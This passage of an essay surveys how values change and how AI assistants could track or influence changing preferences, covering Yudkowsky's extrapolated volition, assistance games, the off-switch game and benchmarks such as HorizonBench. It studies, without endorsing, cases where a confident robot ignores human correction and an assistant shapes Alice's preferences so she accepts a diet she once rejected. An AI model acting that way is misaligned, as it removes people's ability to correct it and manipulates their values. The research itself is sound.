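Sobel had earlier argued, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that the full-information approach is unworkable because no single adviser could hold all the relevant lives in view. Suppose Ana's adviser can judge some lives only by living them. If the adviser lives them one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. After many kisses, for example, she can no longer find out what a first kiss would be like.

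The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, and get all her memories back at the end. But she would then remember life in a convent as someone who had also been a soldier and a mother of five, which is not how the nun experienced it. Sobel also worried that recovering the memories of so many lives might drive the adviser mad, or that she might find Ana so limited by comparison that she thought Ana would be better off dead.

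The pseudonymous writer gwern describes several replies in *Against utilitarianism*. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting some imperfections, as people do with ice cream flavours. Anton Tupa doubts that an adviser has to live a life to evaluate it, because knowing facts about it may be enough. The mystery closet example supports Tupa's view, since Mary could know that the experience was good without knowing what it was like.

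Neither reply solves the problem that Sobel calls "too many voices". A fully informed Ana at thirty may give different advice from a fully informed Ana at fifty, and if we choose one of them, we are again choosing a date. An essay co-written by the forum user crazy88 suggests simulating many versions of a person and letting them vote and trade in a parliament, an idea borrowed from Nick Bostrom. But someone has to decide how many seats go to the versions who are mothers and how many to those who are childless. These numbers serve the same purpose as the weights in Pettigrew's average, and full information doesn't determine them.

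### Extrapolating what someone wants

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a more elaborate kind of idealisation as a goal for a very powerful AI. He starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

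Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition as what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and "were more the people we wished we were". An AI guided by it would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and would extrapolate them in the way people would want it to. Yudkowsky illustrates the last clause of the definition with Fred, who wants to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really because he hates him. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If an extrapolation reduced his hatred, he would be horrified by his old plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

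Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can go wrong or lose authority:

- Spread is unpredictability, as when nobody can tell which of several things a person will come to want.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self, and how far the extrapolation reached it by firm steps.

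Bykvist's unmarried man, who will wish he had chosen differently whatever he does, is muddled in this sense, though Ana isn't. Yudkowsky thinks that when the future depends on decisions people haven't yet made, the AI should leave their options open and wait. That is sensible advice for someone helping Ana, but it doesn't settle what Ana should decide.

Yudkowsky also lets our distant future selves forbid things more easily than demand them. If they would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. He is stricter about what friends may assume. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend shouldn't claim to know what they really want. Yudkowsky soon had doubts about building the rules for the AI's influence into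 its first design, because those rules might make it too hard for people to replace that design with a better one.

### Reflecting in a different order

Idealisation would be much more useful if everyone who reflected for long enough reached the same conclusion, whatever route they took. Yudkowsky leaves open whether different definitions of volition would lead to different stable end points or to nearly the same one.

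An invented example shows how the order in which someone reads arguments could affect their values. Ana rates the importance of family life, compared with independence, at 4 out of 10. She is going to read two books, one arguing for a rating of 7 and the other for 1. When a book's rating is within three points of her own, she takes it seriously and moves halfway towards it. When it is further away, she finds it absurd and doesn't move. She ends at 5.5 if she reads the book arguing for 7 first, and at 2.5 if she reads the other one first.

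| | Family book first | Independence book first |
|---|---|---|
| After the first book | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| After both books | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| After rereading both many times | Almost 7 | Almost 1 |

In both cases she has read everything, so more information wouldn't bring the two results together, and more time widens the gap. Each version of Ana would also defend her own way of reflecting, because the book she dismisses looks absurd to her. So adding that she should reflect in whatever way she would endorse after reflecting doesn't help.

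If Ana averaged the two books' ratings, she would end at 4 in either order. That seems fairer, but averaging would be a bad way to respond to arguments if one of the books were nonsense. Whether real people are more like the first reader or the second is an empirical question. Even if the order changed Ana's rating, some of her other views might be the same either way. Whether she ended at 7 or at 1, she could think that nobody should have a child they don't intend to look after, and an adviser could rely on that view without knowing which rating to trust.

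### Working towards a value

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard starts from people who are already trying to change. One example is a student who takes a music class because she suspects that classical music is worth loving, though she still finds it dull. The student may have to bribe herself with chocolate to sit through a symphony. The chocolate gets her to listen, but it isn't why she enrolled, and she can't yet act from a love of music. Callard calls her reason for listening proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a better reason she expects to have later. Callard's term for trying to acquire a value in this way is aspiration.

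An aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become, rather than designing that person by her present standards. If a piece of music bores her, she sees her boredom as a failure to hear what is there. On this account, Ana doesn't have to decide everything at once from a single set of numbers. If she spends time with her friends' children and tries to see what her friends see in them, she may already be working towards a parent's values. This differs from choosing parenthood for the sake of discovery, because an aspirant wants to acquire a particular value, not just a new one.

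Callard gives a convincing explanation of how someone can have a reason to acquire values she doesn't yet hold. It is less clear how the aspirant can tell whether her inkling is right. A cult recruit may also suspect that the members understand something he doesn't, and work hard to see it. If he succeeds, he will think he was right, but this is gladness after the fact. Aspiration isn't necessary for a good change either. Don, the contented husband who once wanted to be a bachelor for life, may have drifted into his new values without trying to acquire them.

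Ruth Chang argues that a person can endorse a change of values by making the choice that brings it about. *Transformative Choices* (2015) distinguishes choices that transform people through their consequences from choices that transform them through the act of choosing. Chang uses commitment to explain how the second kind can work. If parenthood and childlessness are on a par for someone and she commits to being a parent, she has partly made herself into a person for whom parenthood comes first.

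Chang thinks commitment can create reasons only when a person's other reasons don't settle the matter, so a woman can't make heroin a good choice by committing to it. Whether Ana's choice meets this condition is hard to say. Her table puts childlessness ahead by 6 to 3, but a table of single numbers can't represent parity, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If Ana feels that the two lives are too different to score this way, commitment may describe her decision better than calculation does.

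### Three people who come to love jazz

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann asks when a value change is legitimate. She treats this as a question about how the change came about, separate from whether the new values are good. To hold the outcome constant, she describes three people who all end up loving jazz.

Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert, but he suspects that his jazz-loving friend hears something he is missing. He listens carefully for weeks until he loves jazz too. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system starts showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed.

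Ammann proposes two related tests: how far the person determined the process herself, and whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel, an aspirant in Callard's sense, passes both. Elsa may have joined freely, but the cult's methods then took away her ability to leave the process, so her change is illegitimate. Finley falls in between. They could have closed the app, but they didn't set out to love jazz, and the company may have designed its recommendations to be hard to resist.

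The ability to stop matters most when a person has had a chance to find out what is happening to her. Parenthood would do badly on this test, since Ana can't stop being a mother, but few people would call a parent's values illegitimate for that reason. Her free decision to begin must contribute to their legitimacy even when she can't reverse it. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

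She also thinks that AI systems could do harm by preventing legitimate changes. A system that recommends hobbies according to a man's existing tastes may keep him from finding one that would change them. Something similar happens without AI when a student starts to judge her education by her grades and gradually stops noticing whether she is curious. She has become less able to develop new values, even though nobody has pushed her towards any.

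Farbod Akhlaghi argued in 2023 that we have a moral duty not to interfere with someone's transformative choice, even when we think we are acting in their interest. Neither the person choosing nor their friends can know beforehand how the new life will seem to that person. More importantly, he thinks people have a right to find out for themselves who they will become, which he calls revelatory autonomy. He also argues that the more a choice is likely to change someone's core values, the stronger the reason others need to interfere.

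The duty isn't absolute, so a friend could still try to prevent a choice that would seriously wrong somebody else. It is most plausible as a duty not to pressure or deceive. If it also ruled out honest advice, Ana's friends couldn't tell her what parenthood has been like for them, and she would know less about a choice that is supposed to be hers. The duty also leaves open which choice Ana should make, since she can exercise her right to make herself by having a child or by staying childless.

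### Ten small steps

Some changes are so gradual that there is no single choice to protect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love. Smiling at someone isn't transformative, and neither is having coffee or dinner with them. But decades later, a couple may have lives and values they could never have imagined.

Suppose Parfit's young Russian loses his ideals in ten steps between the ages of 25 and 45. Self 0 would give away all his land, self 1 would keep a tenth of it, and so on until self 10, who would keep all of it. Each self is happy to become the next one and would accept a self two steps away, but rejects any self three or more steps away in either direction.

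Each self therefore endorses the step he takes. But self 0 rejects self 3 and every later self, including the landowner he will become, and self 10 rejects selves 0 to 7. So the change passes if we ask for approval at each step but fails if we ask the young man about the result.

An ideal adviser could warn the young man where he was heading. Suppose each self can stop the process for good, knows what the later selves will do, and takes the next step only if he accepts where it will finally lead. Self 7 stops, because going on would lead to self 10. Self 4 then stops to avoid becoming self 7, and self 1 stops to avoid becoming self 4. So self 0 takes one step and the change ends there. Foresight prevents the drift, but the stopping point depends on the length of the chain and not on whether socialism is right. If the chain had nine steps, he wouldn't change at all, and if it had eleven, he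 would stop at self 2.

The same problem can arise inside an extrapolation. Yudkowsky's definition of distance combines how easily a person could accept the result with how firm the steps towards it were. Here the steps are firm, but the young man rejects the result. If he insisted that the AI extrapolate him only in ways he approves of now, it would stop at self 2. If each extrapolated self could instead decide how to continue, self 2 would allow self 4, and the AI would eventually reach self 10.

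On Callard's account, the ten steps could be an aspiration if the young man already suspected that landowners understood something he didn't, and worked to understand it. He has no such suspicion, so he is just drifting. On Chang's account, he might face two options on a par at each step and commit to the more comfortable one. But parity isn't transitive. Two careers can each be on a par with a third even though one is better than the other, so ten reasonable commitments can lead someone to an outcome he had good reason to avoid. He could have prevented this by committing to the peasants at 25, which would have given him a reason to refuse the first step.

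The Russian seems to pass Ammann's test, because he takes every step freely and could stop at any time. But he never wants to stop, and each step might look just as free if a relative had planned the route and shown him only one step at a time. We could strengthen the test by requiring that he can see where the steps are leading and can consult his earlier views. Self 3 might still go on, but he would know that self 0 would have objected.

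Akhlaghi's duty also needs adjusting. If its strength depends on how much a single choice is likely to change someone, it protects each of the ten steps only weakly. The relative could then interfere a little every two years and transform the Russian without ever needing a strong reason. The duty has to cover the whole course of change to rule this out.

People probably can't decide where the chain should stop by relying on their feelings about whether they would still be themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Molouki and colleagues found in 2020 that people see a change as more drastic when it is negative or unwanted, because they expect to develop for the better. The young man may therefore feel that the landowner would be a different person partly because he disapproves of the landowner. If so, he can't use that feeling as independent evidence that the change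 is bad.

### Setting limits on a course of change

*Constructive Alignment* tries to turn some of these ideas into limits on an AI system that talks to a person over a long period. Kanwal and Tran assume that the system will influence what the person wants, and ask which courses of change are acceptable. They divide her preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of her identity, and abstract values. The system should try to improve her well-being while meeting five criteria.

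| Criterion | Requirement | How to measure it | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers stays below a limit over time | Compare what each layer would lead her to do | How to separate the layers |
| Reflective endorsement | Her final self isn't too dissatisfied with the course of change | No specific measure | What she may wish had gone differently, and how to find out |
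| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to what they would have been under a comparison policy | Distance between the two expected sets of preferences | The comparison, the distance measure and the limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences don't grow, on average | Standard scores for forecasts, among others | Which evidence to trust |
| Empowerment | The system preserves her options when it is unsure what she wants | How strongly her actions affect what happens next | Any formula for the requirement |

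The first two criteria, inner coherence and reflective endorsement, would be weak protection against Elsa's cult. Once the cult has succeeded, she loves jazz in every layer of her preferences and approves of how she came to love it. Daniel might do worse on inner coherence, because for weeks he wants to love jazz but also wants to go home. An aspirant needs some inner conflict, so a strict limit on conflict could rule out the change that most people would approve of. Reflective endorsement depends only on the final self's judgment, which in the Russian's case is the landowner's.

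Bounded influence is the most fully specified criterion. If θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time *t*, the system's influence at that time is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ with the system], E[θₜ under the comparison policy]),

where E is an expected value and d is a measure of distance. Kanwal and Tran set one limit on Δ(t) at each moment and another on its total over time.

They describe the first limit as controlling the speed of change, but the formula limits how far she is from the comparison at each moment. Suppose a system leads the Russian through his ten steps, and without it he would have stayed at self 0. His distance from the comparison then grows by 1 with each step, up to 10. The formula suits this case better than the description does, because a limit of 2 on Δ(t) would stop him at self 2, which is as far as the young man would accept, while a speed limit of one step at a time would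 let him go all the way to self 10.

The limit on the total works less well. The ten gradual steps add up to 55. If the system left him alone until the last step and then changed him completely, the total would be only 10. A limit of 20 on the total would therefore rule out the gradual change but allow the sudden one, unless the other limit prevented it.

Using expected preferences can also hide a large effect. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of making someone five points more conservative and a 50% chance of making her five points less conservative. On a simple numerical scale, her expected position is the same as it would have been without the system, so the formula gives an influence of zero even though she is certain to change a lot.

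Kanwal and Tran report no experiment and give no values for the limits. A system would also have to infer people's preferences and beliefs from what they say and do. Kanwal and Tran describe the missing details as modelling decisions that involve moral commitments as well as facts about people.

The choice of comparison matters most. If the Russian would have become a landowner anyway, a system that went along with the change would have no influence by this measure, while one that helped him stay a socialist would score 55. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for a student might be a human tutor, and accept that non-intervention is a poor standard when someone's existing course involves addiction or violence. The young Russian would presumably want to compare against a life in which he kept his ideals, and the landowner against one in which he lost them.

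## What does an assistance game lose by fixing the reward parameter?

Kanwal and Tran's criteria limit how far an AI system may change a person, whatever the system's goal. Assistance games instead build the person's preferences into that goal. The human and the AI share one reward function, but only the human knows its details, so the AI can do well only by working out what the human wants. The standard version assumes that the human's preferences never change.

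### The rules

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for a human and a robot, which can be any AI assistant. The reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) scores each step. The score depends on the state of the world s, the human's act a_H, the assistant's act a_R and the reward parameter θ, which stands for the human's preferences. Play goes as follows:

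1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ from a probability distribution that both players know.
2. The human sees θ, but the assistant never does.
3. Both players see the current state, choose their acts and receive the same reward.
4. The state changes, with probabilities that depend on both acts, and the players repeat step 3 with the same θ.

Both players try to maximize expected total reward, and the game can include a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The assistant starts with the distribution in step 1 as its belief about θ and updates that belief by watching what the human does.

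In one example, a human and an assistant make paperclips worth θ each and staples worth 1 − θ each, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52 and the human is working alone, she makes two paperclips. If she does the same with an assistant that starts by treating every θ as equally likely and assumes she is choosing as if she were alone, it estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 more paperclips, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If she makes one of each instead, the assistant infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. She loses 0.04 on her own items, but what the assistant learns from her choice adds about 3 to the value of the items it makes. This works only because θ is still 0.52 when the assistant starts work.

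### What a fixed θ makes possible

With a single reward parameter θ, every pair of policies (rules for choosing acts) has one expected total reward, so there is a best pair. Nobody has to weigh an earlier self's reward against a later self's.

A fixed θ also simplifies the calculation. Games in which both players keep learning private information are extremely hard to solve, but with a fixed θ, the human's only private information is the value she saw at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this reduces the game to a problem for a single decision-maker who can't see θ, and that the assistant can choose optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ.

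Perhaps the most important benefit is that the assistant has a reason to defer to the human. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the human decide. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the act is worth 10 to her and a 0.3 probability that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, and switching off is worth 0. If she always allows good acts and stops bad ones, proposing has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7.

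The paper proves that if the human chooses rationally, proposing is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. This advantage shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that is certain does better by ignoring her. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

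The definition has hardly changed since 2016, though the games have become much larger. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a human builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and θ is the blueprint, one of more than 10^400 possibilities. Correctly placing or removing a block adds 1 point, and doing so incorrectly subtracts 1. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the human's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

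A simulated builder needed 245 building actions when working alone and 179 with the new assistant, which built about a quarter of the house. With an assistant trained to imitate human helpers, the builder needed 241. Human participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert.

Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the human broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. During training, the blueprint stayed the same until the house was finished, so a correction always meant that the assistant had got the blueprint wrong. The assistant had no chance to learn what to do when a builder changes her mind halfway through.

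Fixing the reward parameter θ does little harm in a game about building one house. Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train chatbots using assistance games, with θ describing the task the user wants done. A task will usually stay the same during a conversation, but the preferences of someone who uses an assistant for years may change.

### Twenty serious plays

Suppose an assistant books theatre tickets for Giang, who still hopes that Gail will make him less serious. The assistant considers whether he prefers serious plays or comedies, and starts with even odds. When Giang picks a play himself, his choice fits his preference with probability 0.8, because the play he wants is sometimes sold out. A serious choice is therefore 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely if he prefers serious plays as if he prefers comedies, so each one multiplies the odds that he prefers serious plays by 4. After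 twenty serious choices in a row, those odds are 4^20 to 1, or about 1.1 trillion to 1.

Then Gail succeeds, and Giang starts choosing comedies. Each comedy divides the odds by 4, so an assistant that assumes a fixed θ needs twenty comedies to return to even odds. Its arithmetic is correct under that assumption, because if Giang's preference couldn't change, twenty serious plays followed by three comedies would be overwhelming evidence that he prefers serious plays.

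Research on perception supplies a rule for observers who think that what they are watching may change. Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments*, set out the exact update. Suppose the chance of a switch before each observation is h, and the present odds are o. Before taking in the next observation, the observer changes the odds to

((1 − h) × o + h) / (h × o + (1 − h)),

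and then multiplies or divides by 4 as before. If h is 0, this leaves the odds unchanged, and the assistant is back to assuming a fixed θ. If h is 0.5, only the latest choice counts. The table shows Giang's case with h at 0.01.

| Comedies after twenty serious plays | Odds that he prefers serious plays, if θ is fixed | Odds with a 1% chance of change per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 trillion to 1 | 297 to 1 |
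| 1 | 275 billion to 1 | 18.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 69 billion to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 17 billion to 1 | 0.94 to 1 |
| 20 | 1 to 1 | 0.003 to 1 |

With a 1% chance of change, three comedies are enough. The odds stop rising at about 297 to 1 because Giang may have changed since his last choice, however long his record is.

The result doesn't depend much on the 1% figure. If he sees one play a week, a 1% chance each time implies a 41% chance of at least one switch in a year, which may be too high. But with a one in ten thousand chance, the assistant would still need only seven comedies.

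An assistant that allows for change can infer one that hasn't happened. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) describes a balance between identifying a steady signal and detecting a change in it. Even if Giang never changes, there is a 47% chance that he will pick three unrepresentative plays in a row at some point in 100 choices, and the assistant will then briefly infer that he has probably changed. In this case, one more serious play corrects the mistake by taking the odds back to almost 4 to 1.

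The assistant's confidence also affects whether it defers to Giang. Suppose it could buy him a season ticket for tragedies, worth 10 to him if he prefers serious plays and −10 if he doesn't. His answer, like his choices, matches his preference with probability 0.8. If *p* is the assistant's credence that he prefers serious plays, buying the ticket is worth 20*p* − 10, asking him first and following his answer is worth 10*p* − 2, and not buying is worth 0. Asking is therefore best only when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. The assistant that allows for change reaches this range after the second comedy, but the one that assumes a fixed θ reaches it only after the twentieth. Until then, it would buy the ticket without asking and treat any objection as a slip. The argument for deference relies on uncertainty, and if θ is fixed, time alone doesn't restore the uncertainty that old evidence removed.

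Giang could tell the assistant that he now prefers comedies. Suppose it thinks such statements are right 99% of the time and treats each one as independent evidence. After the twenty serious plays, he will have to tell it seven times before it thinks he probably prefers comedies if it assumes a fixed θ, but only once if it allows a 1% chance of change.

### Repairs and corrections

A fixed θ could describe a whole course of preferences, such as "serious plays until spring, then comedies". The assistant could then give some credence to courses that include a switch, and it would learn as quickly as in the last column of the table. But the human sees θ at the start of the game, so Giang would have to know from the beginning when and how he would change. Ana did know her whole table in advance, but real people don't have that knowledge. The reward function would also need a rule for which of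 his preferences to use in scoring each step.

θ could also change at random during the game, with the human seeing each new value. The assistant could include the chance of change in its updates, much as in Giang's case. Most of the method for calculating a best policy would still apply, but there would still be no scoring rule.

People can also be more deliberate about what their actions convey. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human who wants one of two block shapes. Putting a block on the side is the only good next move for the shape she wants, but one of two good moves for the other shape. If the robot's credence in her shape was *b* before that move, it is at most 2*b* / (1 + *b*) afterward. With *b* at 0.3, this is 0.46, which is below one half, so the robot builds the wrong shape, and no other move would have stopped it. The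 paper's solution is for the robot to assume that she chose her move knowing how it would affect the robot. In games like this one, a single move can then reveal her goal whatever the robot believed before.

The solution works well for a single goal but could make later changes harder to detect. If one signal makes the robot certain of θ, and it believes that θ is fixed, no later evidence can change its estimate, because updating never raises a credence of 0.

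*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies a case between a fixed θ and one that changes constantly. The assistant keeps a written memory of a user's preferences. It asks before acting if the memory doesn't cover a request, and revises the memory if the user corrects it afterwards. Suppose the user's preferences switch at most K times in T rounds. If the user notices and corrects every mistake, and each correction reveals the right act, the assistant makes at most K mistakes on requests that its memory seems to cover. With five switches in 1,000 rounds, it would make at most five such mistakes. Without corrections, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T, even if the assistant can ask beforehand, because an assistant that remembers that someone likes Coke won't ask whether they still do.

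### A new θ in every round

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets θ differ in every round. In each of T rounds, the human sees that round's θ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not θ, then responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1.

A human policy assigns an act to each possible θ, and an assistant policy assigns a response to each human act, so the human's acts also work as signals. For example, Giang might say "light" whenever he wants a comedy, and the assistant might book one whenever he says it. This pair of policies can stay the same for years even if he wants something different every evening.

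The researchers measure the players' performance by comparing it with the best such pair, chosen in hindsight:

α-regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward the players earned).

Suppose the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds and the players earned 550. If α is 1, their regret is 350. In the main theorems, α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, so the target is 569 and their regret is 19.

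The target is lower because finding the best pair can be too hard. If the human has three signals, the assistant can have at most three responses ready, each of which suits some of the possible preferences. Choosing the three that together suit as many preferences as possible is an example of the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to do it would also give fast solutions to a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the same limit applies to the hardest assistance games, though players may do much better in others.

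The first pair of algorithms keeps regret to about T^(3/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. The human's algorithm makes a plan for both players and changes it only about √T times. When the assistant tracks a plan that changes *p* times, the regret is about √(T × *p*), which is T^(3/4) for *p* = √T. The second pair reduces regret to about √T. The players agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human acts to assistant policies, so the human can signal a new policy instead of waiting for the assistant to find it by trial and error.

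Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100, which average 0.1 and 0.01 per round. Both averages approach zero as T grows, so over enough rounds the players earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned, or fall short of that by an arbitrarily small amount per round.

These are strong results for preferences that change without any pattern, but they require a lot from the human. The assistant has to observe the reward after each round, so Giang would have to rate every evening accurately. He would also have to choose his signals using an algorithm that plans for both players.

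### Preferences that respond to play

The theorems also require the sequence of θs to be fixed before play begins. Giang's preferences may switch every night, but the switches can't depend on what the assistant booked the night before.

Without this condition, the guarantee fails. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues imagine an opponent who picks each θ after seeing all the earlier rounds and knows how the players choose. Suppose there are N possible preferences and the human has M signals, with M more than 1 but less than N. There are then games in which the regret of any learning algorithm, measured with α at 1, is at least

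(M − 1) / (2M + 2) × T.

With two signals and three preferences, the players lose at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play.

The proof uses a guessing game in which the players score 1 if the assistant names the human's current preference and 0 otherwise. The opponent uses only M + 1 of the preferences, so at least one of them comes up in at most 1/(M + 1) of the rounds. In hindsight, a pair of policies that ignored that preference and used one signal for each of the other M would have scored at least M/(M + 1) on average per round.

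During play, the assistant can give at most one response to each signal more than half the time. With M signals, it can therefore have a better-than-even chance of naming at most M of the preferences. At least one preference is left over, and the opponent picks it, which holds the players to an average of 1/2 or less. The bound is the difference between M/(M + 1) and 1/2.

This argument doesn't work if there are as many signals as preferences, because the players can then agree on a different signal for each preference. The bound also compares the players with the full optimum, whereas the guarantees use the 63% target. Against that target, the same argument gives regret proportional to T only if there are at least four signals.

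People's preferences don't usually work against them in this way. Giang may respond to a run of good comedies by liking comedy more, which makes him easier to serve. The bound shows that no algorithm can handle every way that preferences might respond to play, but a model that allowed only realistic responses might support a better guarantee. If the assistant itself causes the change, there is also the question of whether it should influence the person's preferences in that way.

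### Which θ keeps the score

Even where the guarantee holds, it depends on scoring each round by that round's θ, which is a disputed answer to the question of whose preferences count. Pettigrew rejected a similar moment-by-moment scoring because it would give Chinara no credit for her novel.

Cases like hers can't arise in the online model, because what the players do in one round earns that round's reward and has no effect on their options in later rounds. Fernando's irrevocable instruction about his pension doesn't fit the model, because he signs it in one round and its effects come decades later. To include it, a modeller would have to let acts have lasting effects and then decide whether to score the payments by Fernando's preferences when he signs or by his preferences in retirement. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest studying longer interactions in which the preference stays fixed,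 but that would leave out the change in preferences that makes Fernando's case difficult.

### How well systems keep up

*ColorGrid* (2025) tests the tracking problem in a simple setting. Two software agents, a leader and a follower, move around a grid of coloured blocks. One of three colours is the goal, and the goal has about a 2% chance of switching at each step. Collecting a block of the goal colour earns both agents 1 point, and collecting any other block loses them 1. Only the leader knows the goal, so the follower has to infer it from the leader's moves.

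A standard learning algorithm did badly as the follower. Collecting a random block loses a third of a point on average, and the follower learned to avoid all blocks. When the researchers raised the reward to 4 points, which made random blocks worth collecting, it learned to collect every colour. It distinguished the colours to some extent only when the reward was 2 points, which made random blocks worth nothing on average. A simple program that always went for the colour the leader had last collected beat every trained follower.

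This is weak evidence about changing preferences. The comparison of trained followers used only one training run for each reward scheme. Making the goal switch more often, or never, barely changed the scores, so most of the difficulty came from something else, probably the penalties for exploring. An older algorithm had a similar problem in the Minecraft game, where it learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong.

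*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on preference changes more like those in people's lives. It contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with a six-month history of about 4,300 conversation turns. One user prefers Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and direct advice afterwards. She mentions the new job but never says that her preference has changed. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to choose among five replies written in different styles. In questions where a preference has changed, one of the replies usually fits the old preference.

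The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, while guessing would get 20%. Ten models scored below 20%, which is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history. All 25 models did worse when a preference had changed, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average. On those questions, they chose the outdated reply in 29.2% of their errors, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. So failing to notice a change explains only a small part of the low scores, since the models were also bad at identifying preferences that had stayed the same.

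In a smaller test of 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. The models therefore had trouble inferring what the life event implied, even when they didn't have to search the full history for it.

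On questions about changed preferences, giving Claude Opus 4.5 ten passages from a standard keyword search of the history lowered its score from 52% to 42%. A search based on the user's question is unlikely to find a conversation about a promotion, because that conversation doesn't mention Socratic discussion.

Some of these changes may be hard for anyone to infer. A majority of three human judges picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions after seeing the old preference and the conversation about the life event. But the judges chose from a short list, while a real assistant would first have to decide whether anything had changed.

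Li and colleagues also measured how often that happens by surveying 160 people over 13 weeks about experiences they had planned and the preferences those experiences might affect. After 17.5% of 470 events, at least two of six related ratings had changed by three points or more on a seven-point scale. Some of that change is probably noise. An assistant that assumed a large change after every such event would therefore be wrong more than four times out of five, so it would do better to ask the person whether their preferences had changed.

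## Whose preferences should an assistant serve when it can change them?

If an assistant starts booking comedies after Giang's taste has changed, it may simply be responding to the change, or it may have caused it by booking slightly lighter plays each month until he preferred them. The standard assistance game can't represent the second case, because θ stays the same whatever the assistant does. Carroll and colleagues built a model in which the assistant's actions can change θ, and used it to ask which θ the assistant should serve.

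They begin with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget those instructions and order her fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should obey the earlier Alice or the later one, and the question is harder if the assistant influenced her change of mind. If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. She would end up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

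### A θ that moves

Carroll and colleagues call their model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state s, the person has a reward parameter θ, and the assistant chooses an act a. The next state s′ and parameter θ′ are drawn from a known probability distribution that depends on s, θ and a. Every θ has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ), which can score any step, including steps when the person has a different θ. While on her diet, Alice can therefore give a low score to a burger she will enjoy next year.

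The assistant in an assistance game doesn't know θ, but here it knows every θ the person could have and how each act would change θ. Any remaining difficulty therefore doesn't come from ignorance of what the person wants.

The model defines influence by comparing the assistant with one that always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of θs more or less likely than it would be under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person, even as a side effect. Unlike Kanwal and Tran's formula, this definition of influence covers a system that is equally likely to make someone much more or much less conservative. But it gives only a yes or a no, so it doesn't distinguish a slight change in someone's preferences from a complete one.

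A policy is optimal for θ if it has the highest expected total score when using θ to score every step. A θ is reachable if the person would have some chance of acquiring it under some policy. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every reachable θ.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

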